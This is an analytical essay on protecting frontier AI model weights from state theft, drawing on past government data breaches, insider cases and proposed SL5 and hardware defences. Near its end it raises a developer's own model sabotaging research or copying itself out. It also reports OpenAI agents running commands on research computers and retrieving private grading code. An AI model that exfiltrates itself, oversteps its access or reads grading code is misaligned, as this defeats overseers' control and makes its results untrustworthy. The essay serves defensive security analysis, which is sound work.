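The public record contains only breaches that someone found and disclosed, and these are not a random sample. *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity* (Oppenheimer, 2024) analyses the delay between attack and disclosure for attacks by or against the governments of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It uses survival models, which estimate how long an event takes to happen. The delay depended on whether the attacker was a state and on whether the attack targeted the secrecy, integrity or availability of information.

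Oppenheimer argues that the missing attacks probably resemble those that took longest to surface. They are therefore least likely to have been carried out by non-state attackers or to have taken systems offline. If he is right, quiet thefts by states are among the attacks most likely to be missing, and AI developers most need to know about these thefts.

Commercial reporting also distorts the record. *A Tale of Two Cybers*, a study of threat reports, found that security companies publish only some of the threats they track, and track only some of those that exist. They favour advanced attacks on prominent victims and neglect civil society groups, which cannot afford their services. A company cannot report a state theft that nobody has found, so this bias does not offset the one Oppenheimer describes. A count of published cases is therefore a poor measure of how often states succeed or which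 methods they use most.

Successful defences are even harder to study, because failed thefts do not get year-long congressional investigations. Archuleta testified that OPM blocked millions of intrusion attempts in an average month. Most were probably automated probes, and in some of those months intruders were copying OPM's files. It would be more useful to compare OPM with agencies that faced the same attackers and kept their data. If many of them had also relied on passwords alone, two-factor login would look less decisive than OPM's case suggests.

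Known successes are scarce partly for a logical reason, which Herley (2016) explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. To claim that a control, such as two-factor login, is necessary for security is to claim that every system that will never be breached has that control. A critic could refute this by finding a system that lacks the control and will never be breached. But nobody can observe that a system will never be breached, because one that has survived so far may still be breached later. Herley had used a six-character, lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the claim that such passwords are insecure.

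New attacks can therefore add to the list of measures a defender supposedly must take, but no observation can remove one, so lists of lessons from breaches tend to grow. They also offer no way to rank the measures by importance. The claim that a control is sufficient is easier to test, because a single breach of a system that had the control refutes it.

A time limit also makes it possible to test claims that a control is necessary. A developer could predict that hired testers will reach a dummy weights file within three months without a certain control, then remove that control and let them try. If they fail, the prediction was wrong. Such tests provide some of the evidence on successful defence that the breach record lacks, although hired testers have far fewer resources than a leading state.

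### Past state thefts in arguments about AI security

People who want stronger protection for weights often cite earlier thefts. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the non-profit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, did so in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He presented his examples as thefts that happened even though the owners had strong incentives to prevent them.

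The F-35 fighter fits that description well. Ladish said that the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone, and that China stole many of the designs by first breaking into less secure companies involved in the project. The case is good evidence that money and motivation do not guarantee security. AI developers are in a similar position because they depend on cloud partners. But part of a model is worth little, unlike part of an aircraft's plans, so a weak supplier is most dangerous to an AI developer if it holds a complete copy of the weights or offers a way to reach one.

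The OPM breach, another of Ladish's examples, is much weaker evidence about what determined defenders can achieve, because an agency that relied on passwords alone had not seriously tried to keep a state out. The breach does show that states want such data and what they can do with it.

Ladish also described Lapsus$, a loosely organised hacking group that was not working for a state. In 2022 it stole source code and the login details of 71,000 employees from the chipmaker Nvidia. The group got in by tricking people and did not need zero-days. A state could use the same methods and has many others, so a company that Lapsus$ can breach is also vulnerable to states. However, a company that can keep out Lapsus$ may still be unable to keep out a state.

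Nevo's main example was the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019. A group sponsored by Russian intelligence placed backdoors in 18,000 organisations by tampering with a software company's updates. It then installed further malware in more than 200 of them, including Microsoft, the security company FireEye and several US government departments, and had about 14 months of undetected access. Several of these victims knew a great deal about security, so carelessness at one agency cannot explain the outcome. But all the victims were compromised through the same product, so the operation is closer to one successful attack than to 200 independent ones. The intruders took emails, documents and certificates, which is weak evidence about whether they could have removed terabytes of weights unnoticed.

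The Cipher Brief's opinion column *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites Chinese intrusions at Microsoft, the State Department and American telecoms companies. It also mentions two incidents at AI developers. In 2023 someone compromised OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its AI systems were designed, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. These two incidents are more relevant because we can apply their lessons to AI developers without assuming that they share another kind of organisation's weaknesses. The column does not report that weights were lost in either case.

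Many of RAND's experts believed that most attacks by states never become public. Ladish went further and said that victims never detect most of them. His evidence was that most targets on leaked NSA lists do not appear in public disclosures. This supports the experts' narrower claim, but some victims may have found the intruders and kept quiet. Ladish also expected that a state had already stolen weights or other important secrets from an AI company. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence against this.

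## Routes in, and the further routes open to a state

States can sometimes steal identity data without using their special resources. Thieves took records from government databases in Bulgaria, the Philippines and China through openings that one skilled person could have found. An AI developer has to close such openings first, because any attacker can use them, and then consider the routes that few attackers other than states have the resources to use.

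### Three breaches through ordinary faults

In 2019 an intruder copied tax and social-security records on millions of people from Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. They got in through a flaw in a web application that handled refunds of value-added tax paid abroad. A web application usually builds database requests from what visitors type. If it fails to keep that text separate from its own instructions, a visitor may be able to retrieve other people's records. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent this, and a competent test normally finds the flaw. The agency also lacked a second barrier. A refund service needs to read refund claims and little else, so a break-in there should have exposed only those claims.

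In March 2016, weeks before a national election, hackers defaced the website of the Philippine Commission on Elections, and its voter records appeared online soon afterwards. The site let voters look up their polling stations, which requires little more than names and precincts, but the database behind it also held dates of birth, addresses and other details of tens of millions of voters. Maintaining the website better might have kept the hackers out. The commission could also have given the website a cut-down copy of the register and kept the full version off the internet, so that a break-in would have exposed much less.

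In 2022 an anonymous seller offered what they described as Shanghai police records on a billion people. The Chinese authorities did not publicly explain the breach. Outside security researchers said a page for managing the database had been open to the internet without a password for more than a year. If so, the thief did not have to bypass any security control. Requiring a login would have closed the opening, and a routine external scan of the police's systems would have revealed it.

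RAND's nine categories of attack cover all three cases, as well as the contractor's password at OPM.

| Breach | Way in | RAND category | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria, 2019 | Flaw in a public web application | Running unauthorised code | Code testing, narrow database access |
| Philippines, 2016 | Public website linked to full voter records | Running unauthorised code; bypassing the main security system | Website maintenance, a cut-down copy |
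| Shanghai, 2022 | Management page without a password | Bypassing the main security system | Login, scans from outside |
| OPM, 2014 | Contractor's password | Compromising credentials | Two-factor login |

RAND defines the first category broadly, as making a system carry out an attacker's commands instead of its owner's. The category for bypassing the main security system covers faulty configuration and less secure copies of the data. RAND also lists the OPM breach among those that began when someone tricked staff into giving up their credentials, but says only that this "is thought" to have happened.

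Organizations with skilled technical staff also make such mistakes. RAND cites breaches at Toyota and Microsoft in which someone had left credentials in a public code repository. At LastPass, which stores other people's passwords, the intruder started by exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier, but the employee had not installed it. An AI developer could easily make a similar mistake with a research copy of its weights, and strong protection of the main copy would not then help.

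The Bulgarian flaw applies less directly to model weights. A tax service fetches records, so a flaw in it can expose them directly, whereas a chatbot returns text, and no ordinary request to it returns the weights. But the machines running the chatbot hold the weights in memory, and a flaw that let an outsider run code on those machines would be very serious. At SL3, RAND therefore wants any code that touches the weights to be small, to offer only simple forms of access and to use as little outside code as possible. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who says that for persistent attackers "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and that finding a bug there "is just a detail."

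### Anthropic's ten controls and the attackers it excludes

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls the company uses to protect its weights. Most of them address something that went wrong at OPM.

| Control | What it does | Breach cause it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Egress limits | Slow large transfers out of sensitive networks | OPM: bulk copying |
| Two-person approval | Requires a colleague's consent for access to weights | OPM: a lone intruder could reach the files |
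| Approved software only | Blocks all other programs on staff devices | OPM: keyloggers on administrators' workstations |
| Hardware security keys | Require a physical token that works only on the genuine site | OPM: stolen password |
| Approved devices only | Restrict logins to machines the company manages | OPM: logins from computers the government did not own |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Stop anyone writing weights to outside storage | Philippines, Shanghai: records within outsiders' reach |
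| Short privileged sessions | Require a new login every hour | OPM: prolonged use of stolen access |
| Network segmentation | Separates more and less sensitive systems | OPM, Bulgaria: a minor system led to the main files |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags anomalies | OPM: missing logs, unnoticed thefts |
| Network source rules | Reject valid credentials used from an unapproved network | OPM: stolen credentials; Shanghai: access from anywhere |

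Three of these controls (security keys, approved devices and network source rules) make a stolen password far less useful. Had they been in place, the intruder who logged in to OPM with the KeyPoint password would also have needed a security key, an approved computer and a connection from an approved network. An intruder who already controls an employee's approved computer may meet all three conditions, so the restrictions on software and the divisions within the network matter too.

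None of the ten controls on Anthropic's list is aimed at flaws in public web applications, which let in the intruder in the Bulgarian breach. Anthropic may still address such flaws, because the list is selective and the company says it also tries to follow general security standards. The list gives outsiders little basis for judging how strong the controls are, because Anthropic does not say how low its transfer limits are and withheld some details of two-person approval for safety reasons. It claims only that the transfer limits make a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable".

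Anthropic applies these protections to models that it classes as ASL-3, an internal safety level for models that could give real help with its priority threats, such as chemical or biological weapons. The report says they should protect against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It puts three kinds of attacker out of scope:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through new chains of attack or by compromising insiders
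- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new chains of attack using zero-days
- "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access

Anthropic says that stopping such attackers would take more investment in security than it has made. The security reviews that the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 came to a similar conclusion about the company's defences.

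The exclusion of states is only partial, because the same controls would hinder a state that relied on a stolen password, as the OPM attackers did. They offer much less assurance against a state willing to use a zero-day or recruit an employee. The definition of a sophisticated insider depends on access, not skill, so it could include an ordinary engineer who occasionally needs the weights for work.

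### Routes the breach record barely tests

A developer that closes the ordinary routes makes a state's more expensive methods more attractive.

One of these is a chain of zero-days. A modern system has several barriers, so an attacker often needs a separate flaw to get past each one. RAND argues that defending against someone with two zero-days is very different from defending against someone with fifty. Monitoring software and a few extra barriers can stop an attacker with two, but one with fifty may be able to defeat every barrier and the monitoring too.

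States can build up stocks of this size. An earlier RAND study found that outsiders took a median of five years to detect a flaw after an exploit developer had discovered it. According to RAND, China requires people who find zero-days to tell the state before they tell the maker. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. Zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, but a state that already owns one pays very little to use it again. A company that judges its security by the cost of an attack from scratch may therefore feel safer than it is. The main restraint on the state is that each use might expose the flaw and lead the maker to fix it.

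In an operation called Triangulation, attackers chained four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a Russian security software company. RAND cites the case as evidence that even companies that prioritize security remain vulnerable.

A state can also compromise a supplier. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption machines, and weakened the encryption of the devices it sold, so a customer could manage its passwords perfectly and still expose its messages. AI developers also depend heavily on a few suppliers. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, at about 92 per cent. Using several suppliers protects against a fault in any one of them, but this is difficult when one company makes most of the chips.

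Physical entry matters more for weights than it did in the identity-data breaches, where the thieves could work remotely. RAND's list of physical routes runs from hidden portable devices to armed break-ins and military takeover. Developers often rent their accelerators in other companies' data centres. Jain and colleagues point out that a developer who does this controls the software that serves its model, but not the building, the cables or the neighbouring machines.

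Equipment also leaks signals, such as radiation and changes in power use, which side-channel attacks exploit. Data passing between components is a related weakness. Jain and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers reconstructed a neural network without loss by observing traffic inside a server. This shows that protecting the stored file is not enough, although the same method might not work on a frontier model spread across many machines.

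The main commercial defence is confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected part of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot inspect. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that it was an important next step. But Jain and colleagues say it slows responses by roughly 10 to 20 per cent and most models still run without it. Where companies use it, it controls who may read an accelerator's memory but does not encrypt the contents, so someone who can physically probe the device may still recover the weights.

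Jain and colleagues propose a software defence that scatters and shuffles the weights in memory. The authorised program has a map and can run the model at nearly normal speed, while someone who copies the raw memory gets disordered fragments. They tested the method on openly available models from the Llama and Qwen families. They aim to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy, and accept that an attacker who takes over the serving computer's operating system can defeat the defence.

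### What the SL5 draft asks for

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants frontier companies to have the option of defending themselves against a state's top-priority operations by 2028 or 2029. By then, a company should be able to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to. About 100 specialists, including engineers from frontier companies, contribute to its technical work. In their draft standard, dated March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues cover only the measures that a company must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips, and say that SL5 will need many others. According to MATS, a research training programme, the team is also prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies.

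The draft begins with a network that has no outside connection. Inside it, "weight enclaves" contain the machines that need to read the weights for training, inference, fine-tuning or interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally. Only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run there. AI models can design and run experiments elsewhere on the network, on confined machines without direct access to the weights. Each enclave occupies a single site and has a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. Staff must use encrypted disks to carry larger amounts of data between enclaves.

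Several of the requirements assume that a protection will fail. Where the wider network connects two sites, the company must install two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. A flaw in one supplier's product, or a backdoor like those in Crypto AG's machines, would then not expose the traffic. This works only if the two products are independent, because two brands that share a vulnerable component could fail together.

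The rooms follow US government rules for places where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden. Machines in the weight enclaves also sit in shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Thiergart and colleagues list whether SL5 needs shielding this strong as an open question.

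Chips are harder to secure because a company cannot add the necessary features after buying them. Under the draft, each accelerator should prove its identity, reject unauthorised code, encrypt what it sends to other accelerators, deny the host computer access to its memory and detect physical tampering. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because they depend on the server's main processor for some of these protections, and commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks. Current products also cannot stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to leak data. Developers therefore have to influence chip designs years before they need the chips.

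The draft recommends that companies keep an inventory of suppliers, pass security requirements down to subcontractors, test samples of new accelerators and inspect critical components, for example with X-rays. These checks can catch counterfeits and crude tampering. They protect less well against a backdoor added during manufacture, which, according to the draft, could bypass every other security mechanism. The US government has a Trusted Foundry programme for sensitive chips, but private companies can use it only if they are government contractors.

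Isolation also leaves one channel open so that researchers can bring in data. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to hold all outside data in a separate area and screen it for material meant to corrupt or manipulate a model. They concede that even the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

A company that followed the draft would largely rule out openings like those in Bulgaria and Shanghai, because the isolated network has no public services. This isolation also limits what the draft can protect, since a population register has to handle queries from thousands of offices and a commercial model has to handle queries from customers. The draft is meant mainly for a company whose models do valuable research internally. RAND's SL5 likewise exempts weights in production use from complete isolation, and RAND called for more research into protecting them.

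### Hardware built to hold the weights

A purpose-built device might protect weights that have to stay in use. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which use a key on request but never release it. In 2024 RAND recommended developing a similar device for models. *AI Security Priorities* describes such a device, a "secure weight module" that would store the weights and do all the computing inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Users could send a request and receive an answer, but no command would return the weights.

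Such a module could be safer than confidential computing because it would be much simpler. An ordinary AI server relies on an operating system, drivers and dozens of other components, and a flaw in any of them may expose the model. The module would have no operating system and would accept only the few instructions that inference requires. In one proposed design, the weights are kept in write-once storage, separate from the memory for questions and answers, and an independent monitor checks that the chip performs only valid operations. Engineers might also be able to prove mathematically that such a simple device has certain security properties, which is probably impractical for a general-purpose chip.

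Nobody has yet built a tamper-resistant module for frontier model weights. *AI Security Priorities* reports estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance against states, and predicts that the complete module is several years from production. Engineers already know how to build enclosures that reveal tampering and memory that wipes itself when tampered with, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that these techniques have not been tested extensively on the powerful chips used for AI. A module for weights would need to contain a complete AI accelerator rather than the fairly simple chip used in a module for keys.

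A finished module would still leave several problems. Attackers could still distill the model, because the module has to give answers. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a key module can safely offer, but *AI Security Priorities* says no equivalent research exists for AI inference. The developer also has to load the weights into the module, and someone has to hold the keys and approve updates. A state that could not open the module might target those people or steal a copy of the weights from the training machines.

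Some companies are developing related hardware for other reasons. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips from Taalas with a single model's weights built permanently into the silicon. They produce about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as conventional accelerators. The paper presents this design as a physical barrier to copying, since the model cannot be separated from the chip. It would stop someone who only knows how to copy files, but a thief who stole the chip would have a working model, and a state might be able to recover the weights by examining the chip in a laboratory. The developer would also have to keep the design files and the original weights secret, and the manufacturer would become another supplier to protect.

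### The cost in research speed

Security at this level would change how researchers work, because the SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside weight enclaves. Researchers would have to write their code elsewhere, wait for others to test and sign it, and repeat the process after each correction. Interpretability research would suffer especially, because it involves looking directly at the weights and often depends on quick exploration.

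The draft also makes it difficult to train one model across several sites. During training, machines continually exchange updates to the weights, and these would exceed the limit on how much can leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible. They speculatively suggest that each site could train separately and exchange updates once a day on physical disks. The restriction would most affect a company short of electricity or space at its main site.

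The draft gives no estimate of how much slower research would become. The published percentages cover only the slowdown in running a finished model. The 10 to 20 per cent figure for confidential computing is a delay in responses, and *AI Security Priorities* suggests keeping the performance loss from a secure weight module below 10 per cent. A module that could only run models would help little with research that involves changing or inspecting them, so researchers would still need access elsewhere.

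How much research would be lost is also disputed. Among the experts RAND consulted, the most controversial measures at the top two levels were those likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Estimates of these measures' harms and benefits varied widely. AI may reduce part of the loss, because the draft predicts that models will write and run many experiments without direct access to the weights, and AI systems are not affected by working conditions such as windowless rooms. But people would still have to approve the code that enters the enclaves, which could become the bottleneck.

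A company would bear these costs while its competitors might not, and it would still have to protect its ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a valuable research technique. A state with enough computing power could use stolen techniques to train its own model, so a developer that isolated only its weights would leave the state an important alternative to stealing them.

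### Whether a file in daily use can stay secret for two years

Some advocates of stronger security want a state's top-priority operation to have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years. This target is demanding, since even the lower figure would require the chance of theft to stay below 1 per cent a month if the risk were constant. It also covers only one operation. If three states each ran one, with independent 80 per cent chances of failure, the probability that all three failed would be about 51 per cent. RAND's definition of SL5 is more cautious, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such operations.

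Sceptics think that no set of measures can achieve this for a file that people use every day. Using the weights requires machines that can read them, staff who maintain those machines and suppliers who built them, and a top-priority operation can spend years looking for the weakest of these. Some also doubt that companies would adopt the necessary measures. In their experience, organisations that ask for very high security reject the isolation it requires, then adopt something weaker and treat it as equivalent. The SL5 draft gives this worry some support, because it lets a company's own security chief certify its secure rooms and lists as an open question whether such certification provides meaningful assurance.

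Supporters reply that part of a model is worth little, so the defender can tolerate some failures as long as the thief never gets the whole file out. This argument does not apply to identity databases. Slow transfers, several independent barriers and quick detection make it harder to steal a complete model. Models also lose commercial value as better ones appear, so two years of secrecy would be valuable even if the weights leaked later.

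The sceptics currently have the better case about models that serve customers over the internet. RAND itself judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It is uncertain whether an isolated enclave could protect weights from such a state, because nobody has built one to the SL5 draft and tested it against that kind of attacker. *AI Security Priorities* says that no commercial testing service can fully simulate an OC5 operation. It recommends giving testers some of a state's advantages from the start, such as an employee's credentials, physical access and detailed knowledge of the system. Failing such a test would show that a company was vulnerable, while passing would provide useful evidence but could not confirm an 80 per cent chance of keeping a state out for two years.

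### Attacks run by AI

*AI Security Priorities* warns that AI's growing abilities help attackers to find flaws and to launch or scale up attacks. The agenda reports that AI systems solved fewer than 14 per cent of real-world coding tasks in early 2024, and that the best solved more than 75 per cent by late 2025. These tasks were not attacks, but finding a flaw in software draws on similar skills.

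In 2024 RAND expected deceptive messages tailored to one person or organisation to be among the first attack methods to benefit from AI, because language models were already automating them. Attackers previously had to put at least a little human effort into each target. If a language model does this work, they can approach every employee who might have access to the weights.

Cheap automated labour would also weaken the link between money and ability in RAND's scale, because RAND assumed that a routine state operation needs about 100 specialists. RAND cautioned that its scores describe what was feasible at the time and that some could change substantially. Anthropic's estimate that about ten non-state groups can build new attacks with zero-days could become outdated if AI systems can find unknown flaws cheaply, since many more groups could then build such attacks.

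Basic controls become more urgent for developers as attacks become easier. Attackers are more likely to find an open management page like the one in Shanghai when automated tools search for such pages constantly. Monitoring and rapid response also matter more, because an attacker with many new flaws to try will probably get past some of the barriers.

Developers can use the same abilities to find and fix their own flaws before an attacker does. But they also rely on AI to write more of their software. *AI Security Priorities* warns that AI systems often produce insecure code, and that they increasingly write the files that configure cloud systems, where a mistake can expose passwords or give too many people access. A company could therefore recreate the faults behind the Bulgarian and Shanghai breaches faster than its staff can review the code.

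A developer's own model could also become the attacker, by trying to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a distinct kind of insider threat. They think defences against it overlap substantially with defences against states, but the current draft includes no measures specific to it.

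## Insiders: careless, corrupt, outsourced and overruling

A state that cannot break into a system can look for someone who already has access to it. Insiders have caused some of the largest known losses of identity data. Some were careless, some were corrupt, some worked for an outside supplier that should never have had the data, and some were senior enough to overrule the controls. Their motives matter less to a defender than what they were able to do. In each case below, someone could make a bulk copy, grant access or waive a rule with no effective check, and people at AI companies and their partners have the same powers over model weights.

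### Two discs in the post

In October 2007 a junior official at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, copied the whole child-benefit database onto two discs and sent them to the National Audit Office in London by untracked internal mail. The discs held the names, addresses, birth dates and National Insurance numbers of 25 million people, along with parents' bank details. They were password-protected but not encrypted. They never arrived, and nobody is known to have found them.

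The auditors had not wanted most of the data and had asked HMRC earlier that year to leave out addresses and bank details. HMRC sent everything because filtering the records might have cost it extra. Kieran Poynter, an accountant who reviewed the loss for the government, concluded in 2008 that it was entirely avoidable and blamed the way HMRC was run more than any individual.

The official's carelessness mattered only because someone so junior could export the entire database. HMRC had rules on handling data, but its systems let the official export the data without a senior colleague's consent. Encryption would also have protected the data here, unlike at OPM, because nobody needed to read the discs in transit.

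A frontier model would fit on a few portable drives, though not on two discs. An engineer could also expose the weights without mailing anything, by copying them to a less protected server to finish an experiment sooner. The developer can reduce this risk by giving staff a safe and convenient way to run the model without their own copy of the weights.

### Staff who copied and sold

In about 2006 a contract worker at Israel's welfare ministry copied the national population registry and took it home. The registry belonged to the interior ministry, but the welfare ministry had access to it. The copy passed between several people before someone turned it into a searchable program, called Agron, and put it on the internet. It covered about 9 million people, including some who had died, and showed how they were related. The authorities announced arrests in October 2011.

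The contractor had the same power as the British official but used it deliberately. The interior ministry could have vetted its own staff perfectly and still lost the registry, because it had given another ministry enough access to copy all of it. An AI developer takes a similar risk whenever it puts a complete copy of its weights in a partner's data centre.

Staff can also leak data over a long period. Pakistan's National Database and Registration Authority (NADRA) keeps the records behind the country's identity cards. In March 2024 a government investigation team reported that data on 2.7 million people had leaked between 2019 and 2023, and implicated staff at NADRA offices in Multan, Karachi and Peshawar. According to press accounts of the findings, the data went through Dubai, and some of it was on sale in Argentina and Romania. The team's findings do not establish that any particular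 employee was guilty.

The Pakistani leaks are a less useful comparison for weight theft than the Israeli theft, because part of a model is worth little and the developer may replace the model before a thief has collected the rest. But bribery works equally well for stealing weights and identity records, and a state would value a complete set of weights far more than a batch of records.

### Sweden's uncleared administrators

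In 2015 the Swedish Transport Agency outsourced the running of its computer systems to IBM. The agency keeps the country's registers of vehicles and driving licences, including licence photographs. Some of the technicians who took over worked abroad, including in the Czech Republic, and had not passed the Swedish security checks the work required.

The agency's director general, Maria Ågren, had signed decisions to depart from the security protection law and the agency's own rules, because the transfer was on a tight schedule and vetting everyone would have delayed it. The security service investigated, and Ågren lost her post in January 2017. She later accepted a fine of 70,000 kronor for carelessness with secret information. That July, the press reported the reason she had lost her post, and two government ministers lost their jobs in the resulting scandal. The authorities said they had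 no evidence that anyone had misused the data.

The foreign technicians had administrator rights, which let a person read and copy data and often change who else can do so. They had these rights because Ågren had the power to waive the rule that would have prevented it. Technical controls could not easily have caught the problem, because the technicians were using access that the agency had given them. Nobody is known to have stolen anything, so the case is evidence only of exposure, but it shows how an organisation racing to meet deadlines, as AI companies do, can hand out its most powerful accounts.

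### DOGE and the social security records

Ågren used her rank to give a supplier access. In the United States, courts and Congress have been arguing over whether staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used political backing to bypass the controls on social security data. An executive order of 20 January 2025 created DOGE and directed agency heads to give it "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and systems, according to *DOGE* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO).

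The Social Security Administration (SSA) holds records on almost everyone in the country. Its acting head, Michelle King, left in February 2025 after a dispute over DOGE's access, and Leland Dudek replaced her. *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025) draws on 15 hours of interviews with Dudek, who admitted that he had sometimes made things worse. By September 2025, key members of the DOGE team had taken permanent jobs at the agency. Some became its top technology officials, so people whose access had been in dispute now held posts that normally help to control access.

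Unions and other plaintiffs sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in Maryland temporarily restricted the DOGE team's access. Democracy Forward, the legal organisation representing the plaintiffs, reports that the Supreme Court later suspended the lower court's order. Vladeck, a law professor, quotes a dissenting justice who doubted that the public benefited from giving DOGE staff unrestricted access to the data before the courts had ruled on whether they were entitled to it, given that the agency limited what its regular staff could see.

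The strongest evidence comes from the government's own admissions. On 16 January 2026 it filed a "Notice of Corrections to the Record", which Vladeck summarises as correcting six material misrepresentations to the court. Five came from statements by SSA staff and one from a Justice Department brief. The government made these admissions, among others:

- From 7 to 17 March 2025, DOGE team members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service that the agency had not approved for storing its data. The agency did not know this until a recent review. The blogger Lambert reproduces this passage of the notice.
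- One team member signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with an advocacy group as an SSA employee, and sent it to the group on 24 March 2025.
- The agency had made two referrals in December 2025 under the Hatch Act, which limits federal employees' political activity. It also told the Justice Department that the team had used data in ways "potentially" in breach of the restraining order, according to Mealey's *SSA To Court* (2026).

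According to AURN's *Social Security Administration Admits It Gave Courts False Information*, the government also acknowledged that Social Security data may have been emailed to the Department of Homeland Security. The signed agreement does not show that the advocacy group received any data, and the referral is not a finding of guilt.

Other claims remain allegations. In August 2025 the agency's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that DOGE staff had put a live copy of the main Social Security number database in a cloud environment without independent oversight. In November 2026 the watchdog group American Oversight sued for records that might show whether a DOGE employee stole a database of every Social Security number, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog sues to learn if DOGE employee stole database* (2026). The suit itself is not evidence of a theft.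 The plaintiffs in the Maryland case also draw conclusions from the January notice that go beyond its admissions. In a letter to the appeals court, Democracy Forward (2026) said the misstatements concerned the nature and extent of DOGE's access and bore directly on the appeal.

The government has denied that the access put the data at risk. It had told the courts that the team used the data to prevent fraud and upgrade systems. In reply to Borges, the agency said the data was in a long-standing environment closed off from the internet and it knew of no compromise. After the January notice, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) sent the agency questions. The commissioner, Bisignano (2026), answered in February that protecting personal information was "a top priority".

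The admissions show that the agency gave a small team access to the records of almost the whole population and then, for months, did not know where the team was sending data. They do not establish that anyone stole the database. Auditors also had trouble determining what DOGE teams could access at other agencies. Of six that GAO reviewed, four reported giving the teams access to more than 23 systems in total but did not provide enough information to determine how far that access went. The other two did not say which systems the teams could reach. At the Treasury's payments bureau, GAO found that incomplete controls had led to a case in which a DOGE team member did not properly secure information. At the National Labor Relations Board, it found no evidence that DOGE staff had used the systems at all, so broad authority did not always lead to extensive access.

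Giving someone access can be unsafe even when they may lawfully demand it. Defenders of DOGE can fairly say that elected governments are entitled to direct their agencies, and that the Supreme Court let the access continue while the case went on. But a person with the authority to demand an exception is harder to stop than a thief, because the staff who run the controls have to disobey a superior to stop them.

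### Who holds these powers over weights

| Role | Case | Power that mattered | Who holds it over weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | UK child-benefit discs | Making a bulk copy | Researchers and engineers who can read the file |
| Corrupt | Israel, Pakistan | Copying data and passing it on | The same people, and administrators of storage and backups |
| Outsourced | Sweden | Administrator rights, after a waiver | Cloud partners' administrators and technicians |
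| Overruling | US social security data | Ordering or granting access | Executives, security chiefs, and governments with legal powers |

A company that counts only the people who can read its weights will miss many of its most powerful insiders. A login system administrator who never opens a weights file may still be able to add an account to the group that can. Someone who manages the deployment software may be able to make it send a copy of the weights to a new machine. Cutting the number of readers from a thousand to a few dozen would reduce carelessness and opportunities for bribery, but would do little to reduce the risk from these administrators.

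Executives seldom need access themselves, but they can order it for others, shorten vetting to meet a launch date, or exempt an important customer from a rule. A foreign state could benefit from such decisions without recruiting an executive, by waiting for the company to weaken its own controls and then using whoever had received access.

AI agents now have insider access too. According to OpenAI, five of its agents ran commands on the company's research computers in July 2026 and retrieved private grading code.

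### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider theft at a frontier AI company involved technical information rather than model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the models they supported. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how he took some of it.

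Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files to a personal Google Cloud account. He copied text from internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded those from Google's network. Prosecutors said this helped him avoid immediate detection. A few weeks after the uploads began, the head of a Chinese start-up emailed him about a job as chief technology officer that paid roughly $14,800 a month. In 2023 he founded a company in Shanghai. He did not tell Google about either.

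Google had many of the controls that OPM lacked. It required two-factor login, authenticated each device, logged file transfers and restricted the relevant documents to employees who needed them. These controls are good at keeping strangers out of an employee's account, but Ding was the authorised user of an authorised laptop, so most of them had no intrusion to detect.

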